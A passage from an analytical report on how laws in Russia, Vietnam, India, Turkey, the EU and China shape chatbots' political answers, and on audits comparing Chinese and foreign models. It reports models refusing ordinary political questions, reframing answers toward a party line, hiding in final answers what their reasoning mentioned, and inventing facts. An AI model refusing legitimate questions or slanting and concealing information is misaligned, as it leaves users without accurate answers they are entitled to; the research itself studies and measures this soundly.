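The rule's reach also depends on which chatbots Russians use. Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, said in December 2026 that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models, and that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), a podcast with the researcher Anna Ryzhova, describes how the state has made ChatGPT harder to reach without banning it. Ryzhova also explains that GigaChat and Alice refuse even innocent questions about Putin. Restricting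 access to foreign chatbots may therefore reduce exposure to the subject more than retraining models that already avoid it.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, combines European-style risk regulation with a brief reference to national values. Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)* (2026) summarises the law's main elements as risk-based management, transparency and human supervision. One of the law's principles is a duty to respect Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural values. This principle could apply to a chatbot's answer about religion or the family, but it is as vague as China's and has no equivalent of China's question banks. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, and the government has listed 46 of these, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026).

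Vietnam's firmer political limits come from internet and criminal law. The 2018 Cybersecurity Law banned propaganda against the state, distortion of history and denial of "revolutionary achievements". A new Cybersecurity Law replaced it in July 2026, and the government has since issued a detailed decree for domestic and foreign businesses (Viet Nam News, *Việt Nam issues new cybersecurity rules for domestic, foreign businesses*, 2026). A 2024 decree gives social networks 24 hours to remove illegal content after an official request. The criminal code punishes anti-state material with five to twelve years in prison, or up to twenty in serious cases. In 2021 a Hanoi court sentenced the journalist Pham Doan Trang to nine years under an earlier version of this offence.

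Suppose a user in Hanoi asks a chatbot to make the case for allowing opposition parties. Vietnam's AI law does not specifically forbid a reply, but the constitution gives the Communist Party the leading role in the state, and prosecutors have treated essays arguing for opposition parties as propaganda. A cautious provider would probably deflect the request. The user takes a larger risk, since the propaganda offence covers making and storing such material as well as publishing it.

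Vietnam also has a new Law on Data Security, which bans using data, algorithms and AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order, as VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) reports. The ban could cover a network of fake accounts spreading invented news of a bank failure, but it could also cover a truthful AI-written summary of a corruption scandal if officials regard the scandal itself as the threat.

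### India

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. A junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said publicly that the answer violated India's internet rules and its criminal code. Google said that it had fixed the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on politics.

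On 1 March India's technology ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to make sure that their AI did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry also told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. Since every language model makes mistakes, officials could have read this as requiring a licence for all of them. Start-ups and investors protested, lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require permission, and Chandrasekhar said that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the language on bias and elections but dropped the permission requirement, instead telling companies to label models that might be unreliable.

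The permission rule therefore lasted two weeks, and it doesn't belong in a comparison of rules in force. It may still have affected chatbots' answers. On 12 March, Google said it was restricting Gemini's replies to election questions in India "out of an abundance of caution". But Google had announced a similar policy for the American elections the previous December, so the advisory was at most one of its reasons.

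India has since chosen general guidelines and platform rules over an AI licence. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and rely mainly on existing law. Amended internet rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require labels on realistic synthetic pictures, sound and video, but not on a chatbot's written answers. They also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an order from a court or an authorised official. The short deadline could affect political replies that a chatbot posts on a social network, because it leaves companies little time to challenge an order.

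Indian courts have put some limits on the government's power to decide what is true. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit label online reports about the government's business as fake, false or misleading. The deciding judge found those words too vague. The same objection would apply to a rule that required chatbots to be accurate about the prime minister and let officials decide what was accurate.

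### Turkey

Turkey acted against answers that a chatbot had already published. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, responded to Turkish users with vulgar insults to President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and on 9 July a criminal court ordered the telecommunications authority to block the material. According to Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish scholar of internet law, the order covered about 50 posts and Grok itself stayed available, although early reports had described a ban on the chatbot.

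The prosecutor relied on Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law, and cited a threat to public order. Article 8/A lets a judge block content to protect life, property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. In urgent cases officials can act first and get a judge's approval afterwards. Insulting the president is a separate crime with a sentence of one to four years, and another law protects Atatürk's memory.

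Unlike China's rules, Turkey's Law No. 5651 doesn't list values a chatbot must express or require a test before launch. But a company that wants to avoid further orders has to predict what a prosecutor will consider insulting. Its easiest course is to limit what the chatbot says about Erdoğan in general, which would also remove reasonable criticism.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Turkey, has criticised both kinds of law involved. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) it found that blocking all of Google Sites because of one page violated free expression. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) it held that a state's interest in its president's reputation does not justify giving him special protection from criticism. An order against 50 named posts is much narrower than the Google Sites block, but it is hard to see how crude jokes about a president threatened public order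 rather than his dignity.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, although the EU has moved to delay the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A general chatbot that explains party manifestos would normally fall outside this class. Since August 2026, people must be told when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harmful manipulation under the code of practice that many of them have signed.

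The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines. Once the European Commission designates a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the service's owner must assess every year how it might harm "civic discourse and electoral processes", take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. These duties can apply to a chatbot because it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X, or because it is designated itself. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, which is above the threshold.

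In practice the European Commission asks companies how they manage risks. In March 2024 it asked Google, Microsoft's Bing and six other services how they were dealing with AI-generated falsehoods that might mislead voters. In May it threatened to fine Microsoft for not supplying documents about Bing. These questions could lead a company to correct a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date, but they don't require it to favour any party.

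Neither act requires a chatbot to express particular values, so a chatbot can give a user in Lyon the best case for France leaving the EU. A provider in China could not safely let its chatbot make the comparable case for Taiwan's independence. European law contains values such as equality and democracy, but a chatbot may argue against them as long as it doesn't produce illegal content, like incitement to violence.

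EU sanctions come closer to suppressing a dissenting view. Since March 2022 the EU has banned distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban applies to named outlets, so others can still argue the same positions. According to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), the ban has had limited effect on chatbots, most of which give users access to content from sanctioned outlets.

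Critics object that risk duties can narrow speech without banning any particular opinion. Nobody has precisely defined a harmful effect on civic discourse, and a company that underestimates one risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so refusing political questions is safer than trying to answer them well. In July 2025, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made a broader version of this argument in a report alleging that the DSA compels censorship worldwide. One of its examples was a Commission workshop exercise that treated the comment "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The comment accompanied a picture labeling a woman in a hijab a terrorist, which makes the classification easier to defend but still debatable.

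*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* also warns that overly restrictive regulation could damage free expression, and recommends encouraging a wider range of models instead. This would help people who compare chatbots more than those who always use the one on their phone.

Defenders of the DSA reply that it requires companies to assess risks to free expression, so blanket refusals are also a problem under the act. Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions in court. This is a convincing reading of the text, but enforcement could still favour caution if officials notice a false answer about an election sooner than a missing one. So far the record shows no fines for political opinions. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Its January 2026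 investigation of Grok began with sexualised images.

### Applying the human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states limit expression only if the limit passes a three-part test. The limit must be set out in law clearly enough for people to follow (legality). It must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals (legitimate aim). And it must be necessary, which includes being proportionate to the threat. Russia, Vietnam, India, Turkey and every EU member state are parties to the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the test does not bind China and serves only as a standard of comparison.

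China's requirement that chatbot providers uphold core socialist values is hard to reconcile with the legality requirement in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Interim Measures are public, but a provider can't tell from the word "harmony" whether its chatbot may describe a strike. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, says that a law must not give officials unfettered discretion over expression. The DSA's phrase "civic discourse" is also vague, and a court might reasonably ask for more detail. But it triggers a duty to assess and reduce risks, and does not by itself make any answer unlawful.

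The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict speech only for listed aims. One is public order, which China can cite when it bans incitement to riot. Loyalty to a party's ideology is not on the list, and the UN Human Rights Committee says that states may never use these limits to silence advocacy of multi-party democracy. The EU's aim of protecting elections fits more easily, because the list includes protecting the rights of others, and voters' rights are among them.

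The necessity test requires a direct connection between the speech and the threat, and the least restrictive measure that would work. An account of the 1989 killings doesn't threaten public order merely by informing one user, and a ban on inciting violence would deal with real threats. China's broad duty therefore also fails this test. Whether the EU's duty passes depends on how a company complies. Adding a link to the official election website would be a mild measure. Refusing every question about candidates for months would be hard to justify, and a Commission demand to do so would probably fail the test.

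### Ranking the laws

In an October 2025 report, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranked the AI laws of six jurisdictions by how well they protect expression. The United States came first and China last, with the EU and India in between. The report did not rank Russia, Vietnam or Turkey, and it came out before memorandum M-26-04 put the American neutrality rule into practice.

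A single ranking also has to combine different factors. The First Amendment protects Americans against a general value requirement better than any law in the other countries compared here, but the US federal neutrality condition addresses political content more directly than the DSA does. A ranking of laws also doesn't measure how chatbots answer. Russian chatbots, for example, were refusing political questions when Russia had no AI law.

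In the table below, the details of Russia's test come from the draft decree.

| Jurisdiction | What is required | Of whom | When checked | By whom | Penalty | Are users told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Uphold core socialist values; avoid listed content | Public services | Before and after launch | Provider, then CAC | Suspension; penalties under other laws | They see a filing number, not what the service withholds |
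| United States | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Sellers of language models to federal agencies | At purchase and during the contract | Buying agency | Loss of contract; removal costs | No general duty to tell the public |
| Russia | Comply with traditional values | Developers seeking sovereign or national status | Before status, from March 2027 | Ivannikov Institute | No status or linked state support; no specific fines yet | Test tasks public; no known duty to explain refusals |
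| Vietnam | Avoid anti-state content; respect national ethics and culture | Users, platforms and AI providers | Mostly after publication | Police, ministries and courts | Removal, fines or prison | That they are using AI, not what it withholds |
| India | Remove unlawful content on order; label realistic synthetic media | Platforms | After an order or complaint | Courts and authorised officials | Loss of legal immunity | Labels on pictures, sound and video |
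| Turkey | Remove or block content named in an order | Platforms and internet providers | After publication | Judges and the telecommunications authority | Fines or blocking; prosecution of individuals | X normally marks posts it withholds in a country |
| European Union | Assess and reduce risks, including to elections | Designated platforms and search engines; developers of the most powerful models | Yearly under the DSA; ongoing under the AI Act | Auditors and the Commission | Up to 6% of turnover (DSA) or generally 3% (AI Act) | AI notices, public risk reports, and reasons for removing users' posts |

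## Studies comparing the answers of Chinese and foreign models

Researchers send the same questions to Chinese and foreign models and compare the answers to find out how chatbots handle politics. In these studies, called model audits, Chinese models repeatedly withhold or slant more information than foreign models on subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive. The audits are much weaker evidence that value requirements cause this difference than that it exists.

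### How a model audit works

Researchers usually take their questions from records of past censorship, such as lists of deleted posts, because these show which subjects the state has suppressed. They must also leave out questions that any cautious model would refuse. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. OpenAI's o3-mini-high did not answer about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful. An auditor who gave those prompts only to a Chinese model could easily mistake ordinary safety training for political censorship.

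Careful auditors repeat each question because a model's wording varies, but using many different questions matters just as much. Frank paired questions about China with similar ones about other countries, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and measured how much more often each model censored the question about China. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points with eight pairs but 9 with 32, while the gap for Baidu's Ernie rose from −50 to +74.

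Keyword rules miss most reframing, so several recent audits use another AI model to classify the answers. These AI judges err in different directions. In Frank's audit, AI judging flagged evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, while the judges that Yang and colleagues used missed more than half of the slanted answers that most of their human experts identified.

Researchers compare models by origin and by language. If they ask a Chinese and an American model the same question in Chinese, any difference in their answers reflects where the models come from, along with everything else that differs between their makers. Asking one model the same question in both Chinese and English changes only the language.

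### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually before blocking the whole site in 2015. They put all 145 questions to nine models, four Chinese and five American, in 100 separate conversations each (fewer for Ernie Bot).

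The table gives their results for questions in Chinese. Where they ran a model at several settings for randomness, the figures are averages.

| Model | Year | Refused | Average length without refusals (characters) | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% | 406 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% | 247 | 18% |
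| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% | 447 | 9% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 2023 | 1.3% | 318 | Not measured |
| Llama 2 uncensored (US) | 2023 | 2.8% | 328 | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 2023 | 0% | 516 | 7% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | 2% | 386 | 10% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 2025 | 0% | 982 | 8% |

The Chinese and American models differed most clearly in how often they refused to answer. ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models, but still more than three times as often as any American one. Pan and Xu treated the question as the unit of analysis, so the 100 repetitions did not inflate their sample. The margin of error on each gap is about ±7 points. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the 1989 protests, followed by questions about ethnic issues and local protests. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders or historical events. The order was much the same for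 the other Chinese models.

These percentages apply only to this list of questions. BaiChuan would have refused far less than 60% of the time if Pan and Xu had asked mostly about leaders, and far more if they had asked only about Tiananmen.

Answer length is weaker evidence. Pan and Xu report that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even after they excluded refusals, but this difference depends heavily on GPT-4o, which gave far longer answers than the other models. Without it, the American models average 387 characters and the Chinese models 359. ChatGLM and DeepSeek both gave longer answers than GPT-4.

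Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of a correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did clearly worse than GPT-3.5 on this measure, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM did not. BaiChuan's rate of completely inaccurate answers may look low partly because it refused many questions that it might otherwise have got wrong.

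Some of the inaccurate answers contradicted the premise of the question. When Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, who spent many years in prison for advocating democracy, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" that he was a democracy activist, and added that everyone should obey the law. Other answers left out the main point, such as one about internet censorship that did not mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites, and said that the government manages the internet lawfully to create "a clean space". Others were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

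Pan and Xu sent their questions through developers' programming interfaces, so they may have missed some of what ordinary users experience. In manual tests, they found that Ernie Bot could respond to certain prompts by suggesting a new topic and then erase the conversation from the user's history.

### Language, market and ability

Pan and Xu tested whether something other than the rules could explain the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models. Chinese models may learn from Chinese text that already lacks certain subjects. If that were the cause, they should refuse much less often in English. The models did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Missing subjects in Chinese-language text therefore can't easily explain the whole difference.

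This comparison is flawed because the Chinese and English questions are not always equivalent. The English version refers to "the Great Chinese Famine", while the Chinese version uses the official phrase "three years of difficulty". "The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" becomes "the June Fourth incident" in Chinese. If blunter wording makes models refuse more often, it raised the refusal rate in English, and the true effect of language is larger than Pan and Xu measured. In the later study by Yang and colleagues, language mattered about as much as the model's origin.

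Chinese companies might also build more reserved chatbots because their customers prefer them, or worse ones because they have less money and computing power. Either should affect answers on any subject. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, including ones about Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On these, the gap in refusals was much smaller and most models wrote answers of similar length, which is good evidence against both explanations.

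Comparing the 30 less sensitive subjects with the other 115 is less useful for ruling out the training-data explanation. Pan and Xu confirmed that the 30 were less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. Subjects that are easy to find on Baidu are probably also common in the text that Chinese developers collect. A model might therefore answer questions about them better because it had read more about them, even if nobody had trained it to avoid the other 115. Sorting the subjects also required judgment. The less sensitive list includes the famine but not the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it.

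Models may also refuse requests about China because they are cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests, and compared the results with those for other political content. Ten models had compliance rates less than 10 points lower for the claims about China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving those claims and 70% of requests involving the benign comparison claims, so its refusals reflected general caution about politics. The researchers concluded that political censorship explained part, but not all, of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models.

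Pan and Xu also compare models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. ChatGLM, in the earlier version they used, refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the three later Chinese models. American models changed little over the same period. This is what one would expect if the rules increased refusals, but the "before" group contains only one Chinese model. Pan and Xu acknowledge that ChatGLM's academic origins may have made its developers less cautious. Companies could also have started to comply before August, since the CAC had published its draft in April 2023. ChatGLM's refusal rate was already well above the American rates, which suggests some influence that predates the Measures.

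### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers could look for suppression without comparing it with a foreign model. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a team at the University of Southern California asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese articles. They ran the queries in February and March 2025 through DeepSeek's own API.

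Twelve topics, about 2%, produced an error or an empty reply. On another 72, about 11%, R1's reasoning mentioned at least one key word from the topic but its final answer contained none. This happened most often on legal institutions, politics and history, and never on technology or the environment. Many of the 72 topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek includes short apologies as refusals, whereas the California team's 2% covers only errors and blank replies, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Figures from different audits are rarely comparable unless the researchers defined refusal the same way.

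The 72 cases are an imperfect count of suppressed answers, because a reply can discuss a protest frankly without repeating the words of the prompt, or repeat all of them while giving only the government's account. The comparison with 20 harmless topics is also weak. Only the prompts on the sensitive topics mentioned China, calling each topic a "social issue in China", so R1 may have reacted partly to the country's name.

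The team then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 would have given without suppression. R1's actual answers were less likely than V3's replies to contain words such as "transparency", "data" and "objective", and more likely to contain words common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, such as "innovation". The researchers read this as a sign of hidden censorship and propaganda. But reasoning text contains many remarks about how to answer, such as reminders to be objective, and V3 may have repeated them. "Innovation" is also an ordinary word in Chinese business writing. The keyword gap is better evidence because it comes from comparing R1's reasoning with R1's own answers.

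Naseh and colleagues' main collection of 10,030 prompts can't show how often R1 censors, because they kept only prompts that it had censored. To estimate a rate, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. These rates are much higher than the California team's. Naseh and colleagues also found that R1's censored answers typically contained no reasoning, while the California team obtained reasoning for all but 12 topics. Different question wording or hosting might explain these differences.

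Their tests of other DeepSeek models reveal more about the role of law. V3 censored 13% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3%. Because Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that R1 had censored, any other model was likely to look better, but the difference is too large to come only from selection. Within about two months, DeepSeek released models that ranged from heavily censored to almost uncensored, all under the same laws.

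### Ten questions about Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The questions included "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who is the President of Taiwan?" An answer passed if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty and self-government and did not evade the question or endorse Beijing's claims. The six Chinese models averaged 2.5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1.7 in English. The 11 American and French models averaged 7.7 in Chinese and 8.3 in English.

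Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers himself and used a second reviewer only for ambiguous cases. His standard rewards agreement with the position that Taiwan is sovereign. A reply that described Taiwan's status only as disputed could fail, although many foreign governments avoid taking a position. His benchmark therefore measures whether a model will express one particular dissenting view, not whether it is balanced. Nine of the 11 foreign models also fell short of his pass mark of 10 out of 10 in both languages, and France's Mistral Large 3 scored lower than China's MiniMax M2. But the most extreme results don't depend much on the scoring. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, and Qwen's service returned an error when Ko asked for the date of Taiwan's National Day.

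Ko's conclusions about language are less well supported. He says 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but three of those 15 had identical results in both languages. He also argues that Chinese models do worse in English because their developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. But only three of the six Chinese models did worse in English, and the only gap he reports as statistically significant is for DeepSeek Chat, which scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 out of 10 in English.

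That result is based on four questions that DeepSeek Chat passed in Chinese and failed in English, with none the other way round. Ko's test gives a p-value of 0.046, but it relies on an approximation that is poor for such small numbers. If the model were equally likely to do better in either language, the chance of all four differences pointing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The use of Traditional Chinese is also a simpler explanation than propaganda, because text in that script comes disproportionately from Taiwan and Hong Kong and may lead a model towards Taiwanese sources. Ko did not test the simplified script used in mainland China.

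### From refusal to reframing

Refusal counts miss reframed answers, and an accuracy test may miss them too. Suppose a chatbot correctly describes Liu Xiaobo as a Nobel laureate and then says only that he was a criminal who tried to destabilise China. Pan and Xu's rule would not count this as a refusal, because it identifies refusals by words such as "sorry" in short replies. The answer might also pass their accuracy test, since it contains the main facts. Liu and colleagues found that, in Chinese, some of the withholding also takes the form of deflection.

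In August 2026 Yang and colleagues published an audit that measured refusal and reframing separately. They showed 200 photographs on ten political themes to seven Chinese and two foreign models that can read images, with prompts in Chinese and English. These tests and further ones on some of the same subjects produced 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 coded all of them, and GPT-5.5 coded them again as a check.

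Claude coded 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers as reframed, compared with 4.0% of the foreign models' answers. The language of the prompt made a similar difference, with 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts reframed and 5.9% of answers to English prompts, and every model reframed more in Chinese. GPT-5.5 also found more reframing in the Chinese models, but its rate for them was only 1.6 times its rate for the foreign models, compared with 3.2 times in Claude's coding. With only two foreign models in the study, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

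The audit also covered four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Released | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues describe this as censorship moving from a visible form to an invisible one. Refusals fell by about 4 points while reframing rose by 28, so former refusals can't explain the whole increase. Many of the newly slanted answers must concern pictures that the oldest model had neither refused to describe nor reframed.

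Part of the increase may come from better image recognition. A model that doesn't recognise the photograph of a man facing a line of tanks can't reframe the event, and newer models probably recognise more pictures. Yang and colleagues found that reframing was much more common when they named a subject in words (36.5%) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%), which fits this explanation. Newer models also write longer answers, typically about 800 characters, up from about 200, which leaves more room for a slanted sentence. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare only pictures that all four models could identify.

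Frank's tests of text models in the Qwen family avoid the problem of recognition. On 16 questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5 refused one, Qwen3 refused four and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none. An AI judge rated how closely the remaining answers followed the Party's account on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.3 for Qwen2.5 to 4.8 for Qwen3 and 5.0 for the Qwen3.5 models. The slant was already close to the maximum in 2024, so these results are stronger evidence that refusals disappeared than that the slant increased.

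Omission is harder to interpret than reframing. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 92% of the foreign models' answers to Chinese prompts left out or misstated at least one expected fact, compared with 84% for the Chinese models. Most of the prompts asked only for a description of the picture, so a model could follow its instructions and still leave out the history. Among the answers that failed on the facts, 57% of the slanted ones replaced or invented something, compared with 13% of the others.

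### Which results are out of date

Companies replace their models so quickly that most of these figures now describe old products. Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, as do GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. R1 and GPT-4o are also well behind current models. The image-reading models that Yang and colleagues tested came out between August 2024 and January 2026, and all were small enough to run on a home computer. The older audits still show how Chinese models behaved soon after the rules began, but their percentages are not reliable estimates of current rates.

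*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, covers four newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. In April 2026 its researcher asked each model 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. Most of the questions had nothing to do with China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi gave one sentence on Australia and then praised China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China".

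On the ten most affected topics, such content filled at least a substantial part of 24% of the answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen's stayed at about 14% in both. Qwen's low rate here is compatible with its high rate of reframing in the image study because the two studies measured different things. A model can answer a question about Estonia without bringing up China and still give the official account of Tiananmen. Qwen failed on 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan, including one about Taiwanese food.

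CEIAS asked each question once per language and used Claude to judge the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The results show that political slant persists in 2026 models and varies greatly between companies, but they can't show how far these models differ from foreign ones because CEIAS included no foreign models for comparison.

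### Why the comparisons do not isolate the law

Chinese and foreign models differ in more than the laws that apply to their makers. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They found differences between models from China, Russia, Arab countries and the West, but could not separate the effects of training data, language and moderation rules. They also found clear differences in progressive values among American models, which shows that models can diverge politically without a value requirement. In Frank's tests, Nova, a model from the American company Amazon, censored questions about China at a rate 38 points higher than it censored the counterpart questions.

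Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the possible causes by comparing sensitive pictures with benign ones. Chinese models reframed 18.38% of their descriptions of sensitive pictures and foreign models 5.92%. For benign pictures the rates were 3.54% and 0.37%. The calculation subtracts the second gap from the first:

(18.38 − 5.92) − (3.54 − 0.37) ≈ 9.3 percentage points

The subtraction removes any general tendency of Chinese models to sound more official. It doesn't remove causes that apply only to sensitive subjects, such as censored training text, state media in that text, and a company's own fear of controversy. The estimate also depends on the judge. With GPT-5.5's coding, it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

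The models' release dates don't show whether regulation caused the change either. All four Qwen models came out after the Interim Measures took effect, so the main rule stayed the same while the models' behaviour changed. The testing standards did change, and their limits on refusals could have encouraged reframing, but the 2024 standard already contained those limits before the first of the four models appeared. Researchers also disagree about when the last model, Qwen3.5, was released. Yang and colleagues date it to November 2025, the month the new national standard took effect, while Frank dates it to February 2026.

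Many audits also test products that the Interim Measures may not cover, such as a copy of R1 on an American university's computers or a Qwen model that a researcher in Bratislava uses through an American website. If these versions still censor, the company may have trained one model to satisfy Chinese regulators and released it everywhere, in which case the law affects many products it does not formally cover. But the censorship could also come from the training text, with the law playing no direct part.

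A better comparison would be between two versions of one company's model, one offered in China and the other abroad, both built from the same training text. Differences between their answers could not come from that text, though they might still reflect what customers in each market want. The comparison would also measure the combined effect of China's speech laws rather than that of the Interim Measures alone, because the crime of inciting subversion and the internet rules of 2000 would still bind the company if the government repealed the Measures.

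## Experiments that change one feature of a political request

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of comparing Chinese and American models by giving one model two requests that differ in a single feature, such as the country they concern. If the model refuses one and fulfils the other, its general caution can't explain the difference. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published a large experiment of this kind to test whether chatbots follow a pattern that political scientists had found in Chinese censorship of social media.

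### Criticism and organising on social media

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of the state, its leaders or its policies did not make a post more likely to disappear. Censors mostly removed posts connected with collective action, such as protests, whether the posts supported the government or opposed it. They even removed plans for a party to thank city officials, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013).

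The proposed explanation is that a ruling party can learn from criticism which officials to replace, while organising is dangerous to it because people unhappy with the government usually stay at home until they expect others to join them. On this theory, the important feature of a message is its collective-action potential, meaning how much it would help people organise, as opposed to stating an opinion.

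King, Pan and Roberts then ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), in which they wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites. They randomly varied whether a post concerned a protest or similar event and whether it supported the government. Writing about such an event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, while whether the post supported the government made almost no difference. Posts about a protest in Hong Kong were censored about as often as posts on ordinary topics, which suggests that the censors cared about crowds on the mainland.

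Other scholars have since qualified the theory. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many posts in the 2013 data coincided with official consultations, when the state had asked for criticism, so censors may not be as tolerant of criticism the state didn't invite. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied which users and posts Chinese platforms report to the government and found that the poster's identity often mattered more than the content. The chatbot experiment can't test this, because every request comes from an anonymous "ordinary citizen".

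### One request in twelve versions

Liu and colleagues wrote requests on 18 policy topics, including pensions, online speech and election procedures. Each topic has twelve versions, which combine three places, two activities and two positions. These are the choices for pensions:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Place | Chengdu and Xi'an (China); Paris and Toulouse (France); Ashford and Northgate (invented) |
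| Activity | Recruiting residents for a peaceful, lawful strike; researching a written brief |
| Position | Opposing the government's pension reform; supporting it |

In one version, a citizen asks for help recruiting people in Chengdu and Xi'an for a strike against the Chinese government's reform. The French version differs only in the cities and the name of the government. In the opinion version, the citizen asks for help with a brief that sets out their own view, uses official statistics and answers opposing arguments fairly.

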